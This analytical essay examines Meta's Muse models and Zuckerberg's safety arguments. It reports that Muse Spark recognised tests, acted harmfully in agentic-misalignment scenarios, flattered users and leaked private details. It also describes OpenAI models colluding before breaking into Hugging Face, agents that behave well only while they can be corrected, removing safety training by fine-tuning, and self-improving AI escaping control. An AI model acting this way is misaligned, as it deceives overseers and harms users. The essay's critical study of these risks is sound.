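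Good results from a model that suspects it is being tested could be misleading. Meta found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch decision. Muse Spark voiced suspicion in 19.8 percent of samples from public benchmarks but only 2 percent from Meta's internal ones, perhaps because it had seen public test material in training. These percentages include only suspicions that the model wrote down. Meta admits that behavioural tests can't rule out a model sophisticated enough to make the whole evaluation look credible.

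This also makes testing harder for the outsiders the scrutiny argument relies on. They tend to use public benchmarks, the tests Muse Spark recognised most often. But researchers with the weights could look inside the model for signs that it suspects a test, which they could not do by reading its answers. Apollo made its discovery before the launch, on a closed model, because Meta gave it access.

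### Why Meta withheld the weights

The high-risk rating would have been a good reason to keep Muse Spark closed, but Meta also had commercial reasons. With Muse Spark, it began a private preview of a paid service for developers, and *Life After Llama* says the company was positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. The newsletter called the move to a closed model a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

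In an essay that Meta published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, was up and running. His explanation had little to do with danger, and it makes the closed release sound like a stage in reorganising the company. Safety may still have played a part, especially given his warning of July 2025.

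### The open-weight releases of August and October 2026

Meta published the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer on the same day as the essay. It also promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

The second release took about nine weeks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced it on 15 October, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies Muse Spark Open as version 1.2. The model has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion at a time, which makes it faster to run. It can run on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers, whereas Llama 3.1 405B needed server hardware. A small office can now realistically run a model that nobody else can monitor.

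Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because open weights raise their own concerns, and that the model met the release thresholds in its framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta published a model card, a document summarising the model and its test results, and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

PyTorch's announcement describes tools for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open, which someone could use to undo the extra safety training. In its October announcement, Meta did not describe testing the model against this or give the model's risk level before safeguards.

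These details matter because Meta had rated the first Muse Spark high risk without safeguards, and several of the safeguards that lowered the rating depended on Meta hosting the model. Version 1.2 was a later model in the same family. If the April rules still applied, Meta must have decided that it posed no more than a moderate risk even if someone retrained it. Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge from the model, or found that its refusals were unusually hard to train away. It may also have given more weight to the open models that people could already download. Readers cannot tell from the announcement which of these very different justifications, if any, Meta relied on.

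Releasing a model's weights before its detailed report is risky, because Meta can't restrict downloaded copies if a reader then finds a serious mistake in the report. Meta's framework allows this order, since it requires a report only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". For open releases, it would be better to publish the report first.

Three days before it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, Meta launched what it called its most capable models and offered them through its own paid service (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). In the announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta wrote that it wanted everyone to have "the best models", but the stronger models it had just launched were not available to download.

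Publishing an older model while hosting the newest one is a sensible compromise. It gives Meta time to learn how people misuse a model before giving up control of it, and it keeps rivals from immediately copying Meta's best work. But this policy is closer to the position of Zuckerberg's critics than to the one in his 2024 letter. If Meta still believed that publishing weights makes a model safer, it would have had a safety reason to publish Muse Wonder first.

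### The board's new role

Under the April framework, Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decided whether to approve a model. In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Meta would therefore give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. He encouraged other leading companies to do something similar.

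This is an improvement, because people outside the product teams will have to formally approve the criteria. It is particularly useful for open weights, since later management cannot reverse a bad decision to release them. But the directors will depend heavily on tests that Meta's staff design and explain to them. Zuckerberg also acknowledges that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", and directors may find it hard to defy the person whose votes keep them on the board. Meta did not mention a board review when it announced Muse Spark Open.

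### Balancing AI systems against one another

Zuckerberg's August essay drops the distinction between unintentional and intentional harm. It discusses jobs, misuse, government tyranny, American leadership and control of AI, each as a question of the balance of power. That balance was his answer to the threat from bad actors in 2024, and by 2026 he was also applying it to AI systems themselves.

This changes how Zuckerberg treats misaligned autonomous behaviour. In the letter he classed it as a kind of unintentional harm, but in the essay he treats an AI pursuing ends that nobody gave it more like a rival with its own interests. He writes that an AI directing its own goals "is not inherently harmful by itself", as long as people keep more power overall. The essay describes the problem better than the letter does, because it recognises that the system may be pursuing a goal.

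He argues that no company could build one superintelligence that is good for everyone, because people want incompatible things and a single system would have to favour some of their values over others. He would rather have billions of agents, each serving one person or business, that compete and keep one another in check. He thinks this would be safer still if several companies had models with different values.

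Zuckerberg has a fair point about whose values an AI should follow. He cites a model that refused to help write a letter to parents because it considered standardised testing unethical, and few people would want a company to settle such questions for them.

However, people who worry about loss of control mostly want AI systems that don't deceive their users, attack strangers or resist correction, not a machine that can settle every political disagreement. People with very different values can agree on this more modest goal. Proving that no AI could please everybody does not show that the goal is impossible, or that competition can replace it.

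Competition also works as a check only if the agents have different faults. Suppose ten agents each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing to stop a dangerous action. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are copies of one model with the same weakness, the chance could be close to 10 percent. Meta wants to give billions of people agents, and many of those agents would presumably run on the same few models. Copies may also help each other, as OpenAI's models did over an internal message board before they broke into Hugging Face.

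An agent devoted to its owner's goals would also help an owner who intends harm. Zuckerberg allows for "important legal and safety boundaries", but someone who downloads the model can remove them. He plans to adjust the approach to biological weapons if harmful examples emerge. Meta's own framework is more cautious. The company rated Muse Spark high risk because of what it could do in tests, without waiting for anyone to misuse it.

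The argument for wide access doesn't depend on open weights, either, because Meta could give billions of people a free hosted agent, as Zuckerberg intends. That would spread the benefits of AI but leave much of the power with Meta, which could still change or withdraw the agent. Open weights would give users more of that power, but Meta would lose the controls it relied on for Muse Spark. Zuckerberg's plan for a private mode, in which even Meta can't see what people do with their agents, could weaken some of those controls on hosted models too, because Meta would find it very hard to track a user's behaviour over time.

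### Whether billions of users would show that alignment is solved

In the essay, Zuckerberg defines alignment as making an agent share its user's goals and values. He argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, and won't trust agents that act against their interests. His most ambitious claim is that if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, then "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

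This is partly true. People would soon notice an agent that kept buying the wrong things or sent embarrassing messages to their employer, and many would stop using it. Billions of users would also run into far more situations than any test team could invent. This is the scrutiny argument from 2024 with ordinary users in place of researchers, and it doesn't require anyone to have the weights.

But people often use products that act against their interests. Billions use Meta's social networks despite the scam ads. They may not notice the harm, or may put up with it because their friends are there. A personal agent that knows someone's history and manages their finances could be even harder to leave.

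Users can also like an agent for bad reasons, and may well trust it more if it flatters them. In Meta's internal test of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the Thinking mode of Meta AI was sycophantic 50.1 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was about the same and GPT-5.4 only a little better. In Meta's privacy test, Muse Spark, in the worst of several attempts, revealed most of a user's personal details in at least one inappropriate setting. It scored 78.3 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Users might never learn that their agent had told an insurer or an employer something it should have kept private.

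The most serious failures might not show up in everyday use. Muse Spark took harmful action in nearly half the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, but few people using Meta AI for recipes or homework would put it in a similar situation. If an agent behaves well while people can correct it and badly once they can't, people could use it for years without seeing the danger, and its popularity by then would make the problem worse.

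The popularity of personal agents would not answer Anthony Aguirre's question about how to control something far more capable than people. Even if all these agents were perfectly loyal, their loyalty would not extend to another kind of AI the essay describes, which does not serve individual users.

### Self-improving AI and the share of computing power

That other kind is AI that improves itself. Zuckerberg thinks any company that doesn't devote substantial computing power to it will fall behind. By his definition, such a system directs and advances its own goals. He suggests it could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. It might then outweigh everyone else combined, even if it ran on a small share of the world's computers.

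His remedy is for Meta and other companies to build so much computing capacity that they can compete in self-improvement while devoting the "significant majority" to people's goals. His own figure shows why this might fail. Let *f* be the share of computing power that the self-improving system uses, and let *k* be how many times more efficient it is than everyone else's AI. Its share of the total intelligence is then

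*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

If *k* is 100 and the system uses 5 percent of the computing power, its share of the intelligence is 5 / 5.95, or about 84 percent. People would direct 95 percent of the computers but only 16 percent of the intelligence. For people to direct most of the intelligence, the system would have to use less than 1 percent of the computing power, but Zuckerberg says companies will need a "substantial amount."

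These numbers are based on the assumption that the system does not share its discoveries. Zuckerberg could reply that companies would pass each improvement on to everyone's personal agents. If they did so quickly, *k* would stay near 1 and the system's share would stay near 5 percent. But the companies would have to understand the improvements and get the system to share them, so they would already need a good deal of control over it.

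He also suggests that several companies might develop self-improving AI at about the same time, and their systems could then check each other. He doesn't put much weight on this, since he sees no clear reason to expect any of them to be benevolent. He writes that the companies should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if there is any sign of harmful behaviour.

That would be difficult in the race he describes elsewhere in the essay, where a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" and even a month's delay could cost America its position. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that Meta's progress has ended any hope of an agreement among companies to slow down, because coordination fails if one company refuses to take part. She also questions whether such an agreement was ever realistic. She calls Zuckerberg an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop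 faster. If companies find signs of danger in a self-improving system, each will have to decide whether to stop without knowing whether its rivals will.
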